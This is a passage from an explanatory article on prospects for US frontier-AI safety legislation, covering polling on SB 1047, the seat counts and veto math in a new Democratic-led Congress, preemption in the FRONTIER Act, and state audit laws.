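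Support for a particular bill depends heavily on how pollsters describe it. In August 2024 a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce found 28 percent in favour of SB 1047 and 46 percent against. Respondents had been told that the bill would create a new agency and could expose small start-ups to fines of tens of millions of dollars. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, described the bill differently that month and found about two-thirds in favour. Most people had probably heard little about the bill, so each result mainly reflects the description respondents were given. The polls support a claim that Americans want independent testing, but they can't settle whether a tester should be able to stop a release.

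### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They can now decide which bills get hearings and votes. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators even if every Democrat voted in favour.

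Preemption makes those votes harder to win. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is drafting a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. That would satisfy the groups behind the September letter. But Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, hasn't agreed to her changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

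The election also brought in members with their own plans for AI. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat and proposes federal safety standards that independent bodies would verify, with fines for violations, according to Crowell & Moring. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban superintelligence and create an independent safety agency. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by two Democrats and a Republican, already has more than two dozen House members. Democrats haven't settled who would write a bill. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their authority.

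Trump would be most likely to sign a law close to what the companies have already promised. The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which could include making outside auditors and board committees compulsory. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, told AP that Democrats could try to align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March. But the topics he listed from that framework, such as child safety and electricity costs, don't include testing frontier models, so a testing rule would have to be part of a broader deal.

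States may act before Congress does. Democrats took full control of six more state governments and will hold 30 governorships. Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, is more optimistic about a federal law than she was a year ago, partly because state laws are pressuring Congress to act. More state audit laws would also give developers more to gain from a single national rule.
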